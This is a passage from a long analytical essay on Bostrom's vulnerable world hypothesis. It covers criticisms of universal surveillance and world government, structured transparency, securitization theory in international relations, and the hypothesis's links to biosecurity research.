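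A related objection is that governments often have the power to solve a problem and do not use it. Many subsidize fossil fuels and farming in ways that harm the public, because the few who benefit are well organized and everyone else loses only a little. Bostrom writes that with effective global governance the solution to a dangerous arms race "becomes trivial", since it can forbid all states to use the technology destructively. His defenders reply that a trivial solution can still go unused, and that "effective" may already imply a government that acts well. The second reply supports Bostrom's claim, but nobody knows how to make a world government effective in that sense, and Bostrom does not propose a way.

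Defenders also argue that the measures need not be permanent. The danger may be unusually high for only a limited period, and intense surveillance of a few kinds of activity could end once the danger has passed. Strong international authority in one domain, such as inspections of nuclear sites, does not require a world government either. Critics answer that an institution able to enforce near-perfect compliance could also refuse to disband. This is a serious problem for universal surveillance, but a much smaller one for an inspectorate that can only count warheads.

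A tyranny could last longer if it had no rivals. According to an argument published in 2005 by Econlib, an economics website, a totalitarian state lasts long only if it solves the problem of succession. Rivals make this hard because, to avoid falling behind freer countries, the state has to expose its future leaders to outside influences that weaken their belief in the system. On this view, the great technological danger is anything that helps with succession, and the great political danger is movement towards world government.

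Bostrom thinks a general ability to stabilize civilization requires both of his remedies, surveillance and global governance, but the danger of combining them may be greater than the sum of their separate dangers. If many states had perfect surveillance, a tyranny in one of them would still have to compete with its neighbours and could lose people to them. Under a world government without such surveillance, opponents would still have room to organize. A world government with perfect surveillance would face neither obstacle. In a note, Bostrom allows that either remedy might make civilization more vulnerable, for example if leaders empowered by surveillance became more prone to foolish decisions.

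### A single point of failure

Robin Hanson responded to the working paper in the same month that the press first covered it. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he objected to Bostrom's statement that the drawbacks of stronger governance are already well known. Hanson argued that scholars have written a great deal about both the benefits and the drawbacks of government, so anyone who looks to the distant future for new benefits should also look there for new drawbacks.

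In *Beware Competent World Govt*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson worries that a world government might decay, commit civilizational suicide or forbid the colonization of space. He adds that a competent one with bad values would be more worrying still. Another of his posts imagines a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To live 83 years, that person needs about 1,000 safe months in a row. A civilization under one government would similarly depend on that government never turning suicidal.

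One of Hanson's readers calculated that a world government with the same annual chance of suicide as an individual, 13.42 in 100,000, would have a 98.7 per cent chance of lasting a century but only a 26 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. Other readers doubted the comparison, arguing that political moods rarely jump from one extreme to another and that governments can build in delays, such as requiring several elections to replace a legislature. One objected that war between nations is the main cause of mass suicide, and that a world government would help to end it.

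Bostrom acknowledges that global governance could create a world order with a "single point of failure". Whether one government is more dangerous than many depends on how far the effects of a mistake spread. Suppose each government has a 1 per cent chance per year of making a ruinous mistake. If the mistake ruins only the country that makes it, ten independent countries will almost certainly not all be ruined, while a single world government has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding ruin for a century. But if any one mistake would ruin everybody, as the release of a deadly pathogen might, the yearly risk is nearly 10 per cent with ten governments and 1 per cent with one.

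Hanson's objection is therefore strongest against a government with general powers, because countries can fail separately in tax policy, education and religion, and can learn from one another. It is weaker against an authority that controls only the few activities whose accidents affect every country. Bostrom's argument supports only the narrower authority, though he does not explain how to keep it from taking on more powers.

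Hanson also warns that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that lawmakers who concentrate on extreme cases write poor general rules. He suspects that it is very hard to weigh the unlikely disasters that more government would prevent against the unlikely ones it would cause. He says governments handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and cites the policy world's poor response to extreme predictions about nanotechnology. He therefore recommends improving governance itself, so that people can have more of its benefits with fewer of its drawbacks. Bostrom could accept that advice, since poor institutions also make his remedies more dangerous.

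### When everyone can see every crime

Universal surveillance would also change the enforcement of ordinary laws. Legislatures write many laws knowing the police will miss most violations and prosecutors will ignore some of the rest. A system that recorded everything would force a choice between prosecuting an enormous number of people and letting officials decide whom to prosecute. If officials decided, they could charge anyone who annoyed them with something that everybody does.

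*Imagining Perfect Surveillance*, a piece of fiction published by the UCLA Law Review, describes a different outcome. In the story, a machine called the Watcher is launched in 2026 to report the perpetrator of virtually any crime. Many people expect governments to respond by decriminalizing minor offences or automating criminal justice, but neither happens. Prosecutors lose much of their discretion, and the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches, becomes in effect a way of reviewing the criminal laws themselves. The story shows that abuse by prosecutors is not the only plausible result, though it is not evidence of what would happen.

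Bostrom would reply to such worries that his argument supports suppressing only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. But formally limiting the system's purpose would not limit what it collects, because a camera that can recognize a bomb workshop also records political meetings, affairs and tax fraud. He acknowledges that people who believe everything they do is recorded may become cautious and conventional, and that a majority could use the system to deny unpopular minorities the protection of anonymity.

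### Acting before the danger is visible

Someone who accepts all these objections might propose waiting to act until a particular black ball appears. Bostrom thinks this would probably be too late, and his main evidence is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and eliminating most nuclear weapons would have substantially reduced the risk and saved more than $10 trillion. Yet after decades of effort, governments had achieved only limited disarmament. The last chance to act could even pass before a danger is recognized, if people denied the danger or if explaining it publicly would teach others how to cause it.

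Bostrom mentions the success of the Montreal Protocol as an example on the other side. In an earlier passage about motives, he also gives a reason to expect some warning. A dangerous technology may be hard to use at first, so that for several years only specialists in certain laboratories could misuse it. Screening those specialists would allow time to prepare for when anyone could. This weakens the case for building a universal system now, though not in the scenario where a blogger explains how to turn a newly published result into a weapon and the authorities have only hours or days to respond.

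For such scenarios he suggests building the surveillance system in advance and leaving most of its capacity unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate it. He quotes Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in homes that the police activate only with a warrant. The police might respect the law for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and a later government could use them out of panic or malice.

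Bostrom answers that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by forestalling a worse one begun in a crisis. That is possible, but it assumes that the careful system would satisfy a frightened government. A government in a crisis might take it over, and would then have a working system on the first day instead of after several years. That delay makes preventive policing useless in a sudden emergency, but it also helps protect people from a sudden dictatorship.

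Bostrom's remark that one dominant superpower could suffice reflects the same concern with speed, and he adds in a note that unilateral action may be faster than negotiation. He also writes that the capacity to stabilize civilization need not include the ability to do so by "fully legitimate means". He is describing what the hypothesis by itself would require, and he does not endorse such a superpower. But if a country approached that position, its rivals might expect to lose their independence and attack while they still could, which is the incentive behind "safe first strike", a danger the superpower was meant to remove.

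Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp consider who should make such decisions in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argue that existential risk researchers must count the dangers of exceptional measures as well as the dangers those measures are supposed to prevent. They also object that the moral outlook behind the field's most influential approach does not represent humanity, and want the field to democratize its policy recommendations. Their worry that exceptional measures could be misused overlaps with concerns about securitization, the presentation of an issue as a threat to survival so that such measures seem justified.

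Bostrom expects strong public support for a panopticon after the destruction of several cities. That support would not amount to democratic control, because frightened people may approve a system that they can't later vote to abolish. If information hazards force the government to keep the nature of a threat secret, voters cannot judge whether it justifies emergency powers, and a government that wants those powers for other reasons can claim the same need for secrecy. But a democratic process that takes ten years to decide would not help against a danger that arrives in a week. People could vote in calm times on what the powers would be, what evidence would activate them and when they would lapse, but they would still have to trust whoever examined the evidence.

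### An illustrative comparison

Bostrom leaves it to others to weigh the benefits of surveillance against its risks, which a simple inequality can express. Let *p* be the chance that a vulnerability appears which surveillance could address, and let *a* be the share of that risk which surveillance would avert. Let *t* be the added chance of a lasting tyranny under surveillance, and let *b* be how bad that tyranny would be relative to the devastation of civilization. Ignoring everything else, surveillance does more good than harm when *p* × *a* is greater than *t* × *b*.

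Nobody knows any of these four numbers. If, for illustration, p is 10 per cent, a is 50 per cent, t is 5 per cent and b is one half, the expected benefit of surveillance is 5 per cent of one devastation, twice the expected harm of 2.5 per cent. The table shows how the result changes with different inputs.

| Chance of a vulnerability (p) | Share averted (a) | Added chance of tyranny (t) | Relative badness (b) | Benefit | Harm | Result |
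|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 0.5 | 5.0% | 2.5% | For surveillance |
| 10% | 25% | 5% | 0.5 | 2.5% | 2.5% | Even |
| 8% | 40% | 7% | 0.6 | 3.2% | 4.2% | Against |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 2 | 5.0% | 10.0% | Against |
| 30% | 50% | 5% | 2 | 15.0% | 10.0% | For surveillance |

The inputs in the third row differ from those in the first by at most two fifths, and no evidence would let anyone choose between the two rows. An advocate and an opponent could therefore agree on the argument's structure, almost agree on the facts, and still reach opposite conclusions.

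The relative badness of tyranny is especially uncertain because Bostrom set his threshold at the loss of 15 per cent of the world's people, well below extinction. Humanity could recover from that loss, but by assumption it could not easily recover from a lasting world tyranny, so many people would set b above one. Considering only extinction would make tyranny look less bad by comparison, but it would also lower p, since far fewer inventions could kill everybody.

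The timing argument also affects the estimated benefit. If half of all vulnerabilities would give governments enough warning to build the system afterwards, building it now averts only half the risk that surveillance could avert. In the first row, the benefit of acting early falls to 2.5 per cent, the same as the harm. If no vulnerability would give enough warning, the benefit stays at 5 per cent.

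The inequality leaves out the ordinary effects of surveillance. Bostrom mentions less crime, milder punishments and more trust as benefits, and conformity and protection for despots as harms. The inequality also represents a surveillance system as either present or absent, although a better design might lower the chance of tyranny while averting nearly the same share of catastrophes.

### Structured transparency

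Bostrom himself suggests "structured transparency" as a better design. The system would work only with permission from several independent bodies, and each decision-maker would receive only the information they legitimately needed, with names and faces removed where possible. Cryptography could enforce part of this. For example, five institutions might each hold a piece of the key to the recordings, so that none could open them alone.

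Requiring more pieces to open the recordings makes abuse less likely but increases the risk that access will be blocked in an emergency. Suppose five institutions hold one piece each, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of falling under the control of a would-be dictator. The dictator's chance of getting in is one in 100,000 if all five pieces are required, and a little under 1 per cent if any three are enough. Suppose also that each institution has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing to respond in time in an emergency. Requiring all five pieces would then block access 41 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent if any three were enough.

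Three out of five looks like a good compromise only because the example treats the institutions as independent. A party that wins control of a country may appoint the heads of all five within a few years, and the safeguard then fails completely under either rule. Keeping some pieces of the key abroad would help, but few states would let a foreign body decide whether they may investigate a plot on their own territory.

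Structured transparency also restricts access to information but not the use of force. It could stop an officer from browsing a neighbour's recordings, but it couldn't stop a government from ordering the police to arrest anyone not wearing a tag. Bostrom claims only that there might be no fundamental barrier to a system that is highly effective and "somewhat resistant" to subversion. He concedes that flaws might appear only after years of normal operation, and that even a well-run system might inspire others to build versions without democratic safeguards.

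### Provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen is more hostile to the panopticon. He calls it an extreme solution, doubts that its benefits would outweigh its harms, and suspects that there are other solutions. But he does not want to dismiss surveillance reflexively, and asks whether anyone could design a system that increased liberty. It would have to detect and suppress catastrophic risks while preserving privacy, existing freedoms and most science and technology. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance".

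By "provably" he means supported by mathematical proofs where they are possible and by very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He does not mean that the whole system could be mathematically proved beneficial, since its effects depend on the real world. A proof might establish, for instance, that a program releases a recording only after three institutions have approved, but not that a future parliament would keep the program.

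The phrase is a reply to proposals for provably safe AI, which Nielsen thinks would work only if well-meaning people built all the most powerful systems. He thinks surveillance is a more promising place for guarantees because it lends itself more naturally than computing to prevention and to monopoly. He does not specify a design, but he identifies three ways to reduce abuse that are mostly missing from existing surveillance: outside oversight, dividing the work among people with different motives, and effective competition.

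Nielsen argues that this might be possible because Apple, Google, Microsoft and the American National Security Agency seem to have done relatively little harm to individuals, given how much they know. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens. He does not offer these organizations as models, and he accepts that abuses happen. The comparison is still weaker than it looks, because two of the most likely explanations for Apple's restraint are that it cannot arrest its customers and that they can buy another phone. A system meant to suppress catastrophic risks would need coercive power and could not let people leave.

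His other example, the messaging service Signal, raises a similar difficulty. He suggests it shows what happens when the overseeing authority tries to put its users first, but Signal protects its users largely by making itself unable to read their messages. A system that has to detect someone planning a massacre cannot protect people that way unless it can find the plan without revealing anything else. Competition is also hard to reconcile with near-perfect prevention, because a plotter who could choose among several watchers would choose the least attentive.

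Nielsen is also uneasy about how far technological answers to technological dangers transfer power to the people who design and build them. His concern covers all such proposals, from missile shields to efforts to favour protective inventions, such as Vitalik Buterin's "defensive acceleration". It applies especially to surveillance, because most citizens could not check a cryptographic guarantee themselves and would have to rely on experts, some of whom would work for the system.

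Some of these safeguards could be tested on a small scale. A government could apply divided keys and outside audits to a database it already holds, have the auditors secretly submit improper requests, and publish how many the institutions refused. Good results over several years would be some evidence that the safeguards work under ordinary conditions. They would be much weaker evidence that the safeguards would hold in the week after a city had been destroyed, when the same officials would face a frightened public and a government demanding access to everything.

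## What did security studies make of it?

Arguments about surveillance usually assume that dangerous inventions are a security problem, but some scholars of international relations study how an issue comes to be treated as one. Their main tool is securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the "Copenhagen School" set out in a 1998 book. In their account, somebody securitizes an issue by presenting it as a threat to the survival of something valuable, the "referent object", and demanding extraordinary measures to protect it. If the audience agrees, the issue leaves ordinary politics, and governments can do things that voters or courts would normally resist. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a study of AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China, describes security as "not an objective condition" but a status that people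 construct. The danger itself may still be real, as with a deadly pathogen, but the way a minister describes it may affect whether the government responds with a vaccination campaign or a state of emergency.

The theory developed around threats, which are direct and looming, like an army massing on a border. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, contrast these with risks, which are conditions that make later harm possible and may be uncertain and distant. The difference affects how far emergency measures can spread. Measures against an army have a specific target and can end when it withdraws, whereas guarding against the possibility that somebody will one day raise an army would have to cover everyone, with no clear point at which to stop.

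Bostrom's hypothesis concerns a risk in this sense, because nobody has identified the black ball and the semi-anarchic default condition is a standing feature of the world. His paper still has much of the form of a securitizing move. In it he names a referent object (civilization), a danger to it and the extraordinary measures that might avert the danger. He does not call for those measures, however, and declines to say whether their benefits outweigh their harms. Several headlines in 2019 added that call to his argument.

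### Sears's existential security

Nathan Sears, then a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, proposed a framework for security policy with the survival of humanity at its core. His paper, *Existential security* (Sears, 2020), appeared in the same journal as Bostrom's, a year later. The framework addresses "anthropogenic existential threats", which originate in human agency and could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to human extinction. Sears argues that existing frameworks handle these threats badly because "human security" focuses on individuals and "national security" on states. He also argues that applying the national frame could make the danger worse. For example, a government that fears a rival's weapon may respond by building the same weapon.

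Hobson and Corry write that Sears follows Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord in holding that technology increasingly threatens humankind's existence. The work of Bostrom's that they cite for this is an article on existential risk from 2013. The abstract of Sears's own article does not mention the vulnerable world hypothesis, so the clearest debt is to the older idea. His framework and Bostrom's general protection differ mostly in their remedies:

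| | Existential security (Sears) | General protection (Bostrom) |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Humankind | Civilization |
| Least harm that counts | Collapse of civilization | Harm as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a lasting fall of more than half in world GDP |
| Means | Comprehensive capabilities, mutual restraint, resilience | Preventive policing, global governance |
| Who acts | States and global political institutions | States, with a global institution or one dominant power above them |

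Mutual restraint suits the dangers that Bostrom classes as Type-2a, in which a few governments have the means of destruction and each fears the others. It does little about "easy nukes", because a treaty between governments would not stop a nihilist from building a bomb with a battery and two sheets of glass. Resilience, the capacity to withstand an attack and recover, could help in both cases, though less if the attacks continued.

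The two frameworks conflict most clearly over Bostrom's remark that one sufficiently dominant superpower would satisfy the hypothesis. A state would probably seek such dominance in the name of national security, a frame that Sears thinks could make existential threats worse. However, he objects to a general habit of governments and does not direct his criticism at Bostrom.

In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, published in 2021, Sears argued that humanity's capacity to destroy itself amounts to a material revolution in international politics, which overturns established ideas about security and survival. In another paper, he argued that only the United States, Russia and China have the material capacity to destroy humanity, and that these three should therefore count as the great powers. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, by contrast, might number thousands, and nobody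 can name its members beforehand.

In a doctoral thesis, Sears examined why the great powers had agreed that nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter were existential threats that required extraordinary action, but had reached no such agreement on climate change, biodiversity loss, AI, nuclear prohibition or the international control of atomic energy. The successes bear on Bostrom's case for global governance because, if Sears was right about them, states can sometimes cooperate on the gravest dangers without any authority above them.

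Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, questioned the list in *Nathan Sears* (2023). He doubted that the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and launched the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also thought Sears had missed a good example of cooperation, the control of anti-ballistic missiles. The Soviet case shows that governments can agree that something threatens everybody and still break the agreement. This favours Bostrom, who wants a mechanism that works reliably when a state has strong reasons to cheat.

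### Hobson and Corry's criticism

*Global Policy* marked Sears's death in March 2023 with a forum on his work. In their introduction, Lecavalier and Stiles (2023) report that his 2020 article was still the most cited publication of the journal's programme for early-career researchers. Tom Hobson of Cambridge and Olaf Corry of Leeds wrote the forum's main discussion of the vulnerable world hypothesis and gave it almost the same title as Sears's article.

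They first criticize existential risk scholars in general for treating risks as hard facts and security as attainable and good, without asking what political effects either concept has. They attribute this to the field's roots in positivism and rationalism, and to its limited contact with sociology and critical work on security. As a result, they say, the field's scholars recommend securing humanity against more and more things, including the spread of knowledge and scientific research. They call Bostrom's hypothesis the "most dramatic indication to date" that this uncritical approach may lead to surveillance of the whole planet and pre-emptive "micro-policing".

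Bostrom's reference list supports part of this. He cites strategists and scholars of nuclear deterrence, such as Thomas Schelling, Scott Sagan and Kenneth Waltz, but nothing by Buzan. "Uncritical" is too strong for his attitude to surveillance, since he discusses despots, intolerant majorities and captured world governments. It better describes his starting point. He asks what security would require and what its drawbacks would be, but he hardly considers what happens when somebody declares civilization the thing to be protected.

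Hobson and Corry also question the word "humanity". They point out that people have long disputed who counts as human, and that colonizers excluded some peoples as "savages" who belonged to nature. Citing Cremer and Kemp, they add that speaking of one vulnerable humanity can hide large differences in who produces extreme risks and who suffers from them. Bostrom's threshold shows how this can happen. About 660 million people live in Latin America and the Caribbean, roughly 8 per cent of the world's population. A disaster that killed all of them and nobody else would fall short of his 15 per cent threshold for deaths, and the direct loss of output would be far below his other threshold, half of world GDP. Bostrom would not call such a disaster minor, but because his measure adds everyone together, the destruction of a whole region's societies does not count as the end of a civilization.

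Hobson and Corry next object to the merging of risks with threats. If a possibility of harm can justify emergency measures, those measures can spread much further than intended. They say that Bostrom advocates extensive exceptional measures against the conditions that make a threat possible, although he declines to judge the overall balance. Their description is otherwise accurate for general protection, which would have to be in place before anybody knew what it was for.

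Governments can take a risk seriously without using emergency powers. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that managing risks within conventional policymaking allows more sustainable and cooperative responses than identifying threats does. Most of Bostrom's partial measures, such as licences, background checks and rules for sellers of laboratory equipment, are ordinary regulation that legislatures can debate and amend and courts can review. The criticism therefore applies much more to his general protection than to the measures he suggests starting with.

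### Who would decide?

Sears assumed that the logic of security stays the same when the thing to be protected changes from a state to humankind. Hobson and Corry doubt this because Wæver modelled securitization on the national security practices that grew up from about 1940, when governments began replacing ministries of war with institutions of "national security". Wæver was replying to scholars who wanted to extend the idea of security to the environment, poverty and gender equality, but had not considered how its emergency measures and its division of the world into "us" and "them" would affect those subjects. On this reading, Sears adopted as a method something that Wæver had described partly as a warning.

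A planetary version might therefore keep the habits of national security, including the assumption that somebody must be in command. Hobson and Corry draw on Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, when normal rules no longer apply. Somebody would have to define the humanity that needs protection and choose how to protect it. They fear that a "global security elite" would do this from within existing international hierarchies, and that a powerful group would present its own interests as humanity's. They add that liberal states have often justified wars and interventions as ways of securing human life.

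Bostrom's paper makes this fear concrete. He writes that a state would be a "delinquent member of the international community" if it refused, on grounds of privacy, to watch its citizens for anyone preparing a pandemic. He likens such a state, even if its institutions otherwise worked admirably, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, and says other states would have grounds for complaint. He does not say who would decide whether the danger was real, or what the complaining states could do to a democracy that disagreed.

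His limit on what the system should suppress raises the same difficulty. An act must be disapproved of both by the broad public and by a very large supermajority of "power-weighted domestic stakeholders". The second condition presumably reflects what a government could enforce in practice, but it also gives the powerful more say than others over what counts as intolerable and gives people in other countries no say.

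None of this bears on whether the hypothesis is true. If an easily made pathogen could kill a billion people, it could do so no matter who had spoken for humanity. Hobson and Corry offer no alternative plan for that case, and they credit Sears with raising the problem of what security should mean when disasters cross every border. They also consider the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty's suggestion that people might find a common humanity that comes before politics. They think this might be desirable, but that any idea of a global interest already reflects particular political positions, because the world is still divided into many unequal societies.

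### The case for securitizing

Belfield's tribute is the closest the forum comes to a defence of Sears. He grants that securitization is dangerous because it can justify illegitimate or counterproductive policies, but he thinks it may be important, even necessary, for motivating action and cooperation between states. When Sears presented his paper to the Cambridge centre in May 2020, it caused much debate and prompted a draft paper disagreeing with it. Belfield still ends by urging his readers to persuade the great powers that the risks are real and require extraordinary action.

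The defence is persuasive where ordinary politics has failed for decades, as with nuclear disarmament, but it does not establish which extraordinary actions governments would take. An emergency could lead them to dismantle their warheads together, as Sears's mutual restraint would require, or it could lead each of them to build more.

Sears anticipated Hobson and Corry's criticism about who defines humanity. Belfield quotes him asking in September 2020, after reading an article on race and apocalyptic thinking, "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" Sears admitted that his own work was guilty of "papering-over difference". He thought that different communities might put different threats first and imagine different responses, so making existential risk a global priority would require a truly global discussion.

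In *Existential security and the governance challenge*, published in the same issue of the journal, the political scientist Steven Bernstein (2023) examined the "antinomies", or contradictions, of securitization.

### Anarchy above and below the state

Hobson and Corry concentrate on Bostrom's remedies, but his diagnosis overlaps with an older part of the discipline, the theory of anarchy. Realists in international relations hold that states must protect themselves because no government stands above them. Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition includes this anarchy "at the top", but it also covers gaps in control inside states, which he calls anarchy "at the bottom". He treats anarchy as a matter of degree and tries to stay neutral between schools of thought.

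Treating anarchy as a matter of degree changes what counts as leaving it. Many realists would call a world with one overwhelmingly strong state anarchic, because that state governs only its own citizens. Bostrom writes in another note that if one actor could impose its will on all the rest, a weak or latent form of global governance would presumably exist already. He can therefore count a superpower as a possible solution. A realist would be more likely to expect other states to arm themselves or ally against it.

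Bostrom's argument about the most powerful states is fairly conventional. His "safe first strike" scenario is an extreme case of a problem that deterrence theorists have studied since the 1950s, and his notes suggest that it was closer to reality than the story implies. He quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled a period in the Cold War when the Americans could identify individual Soviet submarines and knew exactly where they were. The commander believed that the United States could have done serious damage to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice. If he was right, the forces that many strategists credit with keeping the peace were for a time less secure than people assumed. Bostrom adds that better sensors, data processing, AI and drones now threaten to undermine deterrence again, especially for states with small arsenals.

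Bostrom departs further from realism in his view of order within states. Realists usually take each state's control of its own territory for granted, but he thinks gaps in that control could become as dangerous as the absence of a world government.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney connected technology with world order in *Bounding Power* (2007), long before the vulnerable world hypothesis appeared. He argued that people's security depends on avoiding both anarchy, where rivals can kill them, and hierarchy, where an unchecked ruler can. As technology becomes more destructive, anarchy becomes harder to survive over larger areas, and nuclear weapons extend the problem to the whole planet. Deudney proposes a system of mutual restraints, modelled on a republic whose parts check one another, and rejects a world state with concentrated power. Hobson and Corry also cite his later idea of "planetary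 geopolitics", the politics that a global machine civilization produces. They place it near the work of early nuclear-age thinkers such as Bertrand Russell and John Herz.

Deudney and Bostrom therefore agree that a once-tolerable degree of anarchy can become fatal as weapons improve. They differ over hierarchy. Bostrom mentions the danger of a captured world government but leaves it out of the hypothesis, so a dominant superpower can satisfy the hypothesis and still be a bad idea. Deudney's definition of security includes freedom from domination, so for him such a superpower would not be a solution. Sears's idea of mutual restraint is closer to Deudney's view, and his 2021 article builds on "historical security materialism", Deudney's term for the study of how material conditions shape security. Bostrom does not cite Deudney, so the resemblance between them is best treated as a parallel.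 Bostrom's account would still have been stronger with a theory of how to limit the dangers of anarchy and hierarchy at once.

### Omniviolence and recent work

Phil Torres, a scholar of global catastrophic risks, made fuller use of Bostrom's paper than any other security writer soon after its publication. *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn’t Ready* appeared in the magazine *Nautilus* in October 2019. Torres takes the word "omniviolence" from Deudney and uses it for what can happen when technology lets anyone attack anyone else, anywhere and on a large scale. Torres measures it by the ratio of killers to killed and says this ratio is falling.

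The main example comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A quadcopter an inch across could carry a gram or two of explosive, enough to pierce a skull, and one lorry could hold about three million of them. Three lorries could release some ten million over New York. If one in ten hit a target, three attackers would kill about a million people. That would be an unprecedented massacre, but it would take some 1,200 such attacks to kill 15 per cent of humanity. Omniviolence can therefore be a serious danger even if Bostrom's hypothesis is false.

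Torres is mainly concerned with what would happen to the state. Thomas Hobbes justified government as a bargain in which people give up some freedoms in return for protection. If a blackmailer can threaten people in another country and that country's police cannot arrest him, the victims' government has failed to provide that protection. Torres takes this case from *The Future of Violence* (2015) by Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum. They share Bostrom's concern, but their book came out before his working paper, so they cannot have drawn on his hypothesis.

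Torres uses the hypothesis by name and presents the High-tech Panopticon as a possible response. According to Torres, Bostrom considers universal surveillance the only defence against a global catastrophe. This summary omits global governance and the dangers that surveillance would not address. Torres is reluctantly open to the panopticon, the most drastic remedy, calling it dystopian but allowing that it may be better than one catastrophe after another. Torres also suggests putting a fair superintelligent algorithm in charge, but immediately calls the idea fantastical, and grants that much of the problem would not arise if defensive technologies outpace offensive ones, as they may. Bostrom's paper itself cites a 2018 work by Torres.

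More recent scholarship has continued Sears's line of inquiry under the name "macrosecuritization", Buzan and Wæver's term for securitization on a scale larger than the state. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, examine nuclear weapons and climate change. They find that policymakers in a system built around states tend to "eternalize" global existential threats, or treat them as permanent. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses the atomic bomb as a case study of how an existentially dangerous technology gets adopted and then locked in. Both papers, like Bostrom's, deal with technology that states fail to control, but they focus on a stage the urn image leaves out, when governments have come to depend on an invention or grown used to it.

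Rhys Lewis-Jones, a doctoral candidate at Cardiff University, also draws on Sears. In *Nuclear deterrence or nuclear collapse?*, Lewis-Jones (2025) argues that a nuclear war between great powers would mean the collapse of human civilization and that the danger demands deliberate and urgent action. His thesis combines Sears's existential security with Rita Floyd's work on when securitization is morally justified, and aims to offer an alternative to the neorealist and just-war cases for nuclear deterrence. He shares Bostrom's concern, but he names Sears and Floyd as his foundations, so his project is not evidence that the vulnerable world hypothesis has influenced nuclear scholarship. Floyd's approach could still help in judging Bostrom's remedies, because under it emergency measures may be justified, but their advocates must show that they are.

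## What did biosecurity writers take from it?

Most of the practical advice in Bostrom's paper concerns biology, though its most vivid scenes involve nuclear weapons. If the paper changed any field's practice, that field is probably biosecurity, the effort to prevent the accidental or deliberate release of dangerous organisms. Biosecurity writers share many of his worries, but the work closest to his argument mostly draws on other sources, and some of it influenced him.

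### Why biology is the leading candidate

Bostrom calls his scenario of five semi-skilled people making a pathogen that kills billions "moderately easy bio-doom". If 100 such teams tried to build small nuclear bombs, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, they would destroy about five cities. If they tried to make the pathogen with the same chance of success, there would be a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one team would succeed and kill billions.

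A pathogen is worse than a nuclear bomb because it copies itself. The Hoover Institution's *Biosecurity Really* illustrates the difference with a 1966 accident in which the American military dropped four hydrogen bombs in Spain. None caused a nuclear explosion, and the military recovered the last one from the sea after nearly four months. A self-reproducing weapon might spread from where it fell.

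Biotechnology is also harder to give up than most dangerous technologies. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) points out that, unlike nuclear weapons, it needs no heavy industry and has enormous public support. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), which predates Bostrom's working paper, holds that any technical civilization can be expected to develop biotechnology, and that it is inescapably threatening because the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons. A government can discourage laser isotope separation with little harm to anyone, but discouraging the study of disease would hold back medicine.

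COVID-19 had killed perhaps 20 million people by the end of 2022, about 0.25 per cent of humanity. Devastation as Bostrom defines it would take 60 times as many deaths. In *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023) describe one way a pandemic might kill that many. In their "Wildfire" scenario, the people who deliver food, water, power and law enforcement die, fall ill or refuse to work, and society collapses. Fear could cause this collapse even while infections were falling. The loss of industrial fertilizer alone, they write, would cause three billion people to starve. The mechanism is closer to Manheim's fragile world than to a black ball, since most deaths would come from the failure of systems people depend on.

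Gopal and colleagues also give figures for how quickly vaccines can arrive and how quickly a virus can spread. Manufacturers needed 586 days to develop COVID-19 vaccines and deliver them to a billion people, and the United States aims to make a vaccine widely available to its own residents within 130 days. But the Omicron variant infected about a quarter of North Americans and nearly half of Europeans within 100 days of its detection. Bostrom is therefore right to doubt that vaccines would be enough against a fast-spreading respiratory virus.

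Biological danger can come from states as well as individuals. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, found no evidence that any state had directly tried to develop a biological weapon that posed an existential risk, but they warned that the logic of deterrence could give states a reason to. In Bostrom's terms that is a Type-2a vulnerability, and background checks on laboratory staff would not address it. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* accordingly concentrates on states' intentions, and proposes more transparency, better ways to trace attacks to their source, and accountability for breaking the norm against such weapons.

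### Information hazards and a shared ancestry

The clearest link between Bostrom's paper and biosecurity research is his citation of earlier work in the field. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at Bostrom's institute, argued that biological information, more than biological material, is increasingly the main security concern, and that existing safeguards handle it badly. Bostrom makes the same point in nearly the same words in a note to the 2019 article, and cites them for it. They recommend judging the hazard before the research begins, asking how much the result would help good and bad actors, and publishing in whatever way most disadvantages the bad ones.

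In October 2018, a month before the press began covering the hypothesis, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a very similar argument. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, stated the Type-1 claim when he wrote that a world in which many individuals can inflict mass harm on their own is "not a world likely to endure". But the works by Bostrom that he cites are a 2011 paper on information hazards and a 2013 paper on existential risk. The arguments are similar because both men were developing the same earlier ideas.

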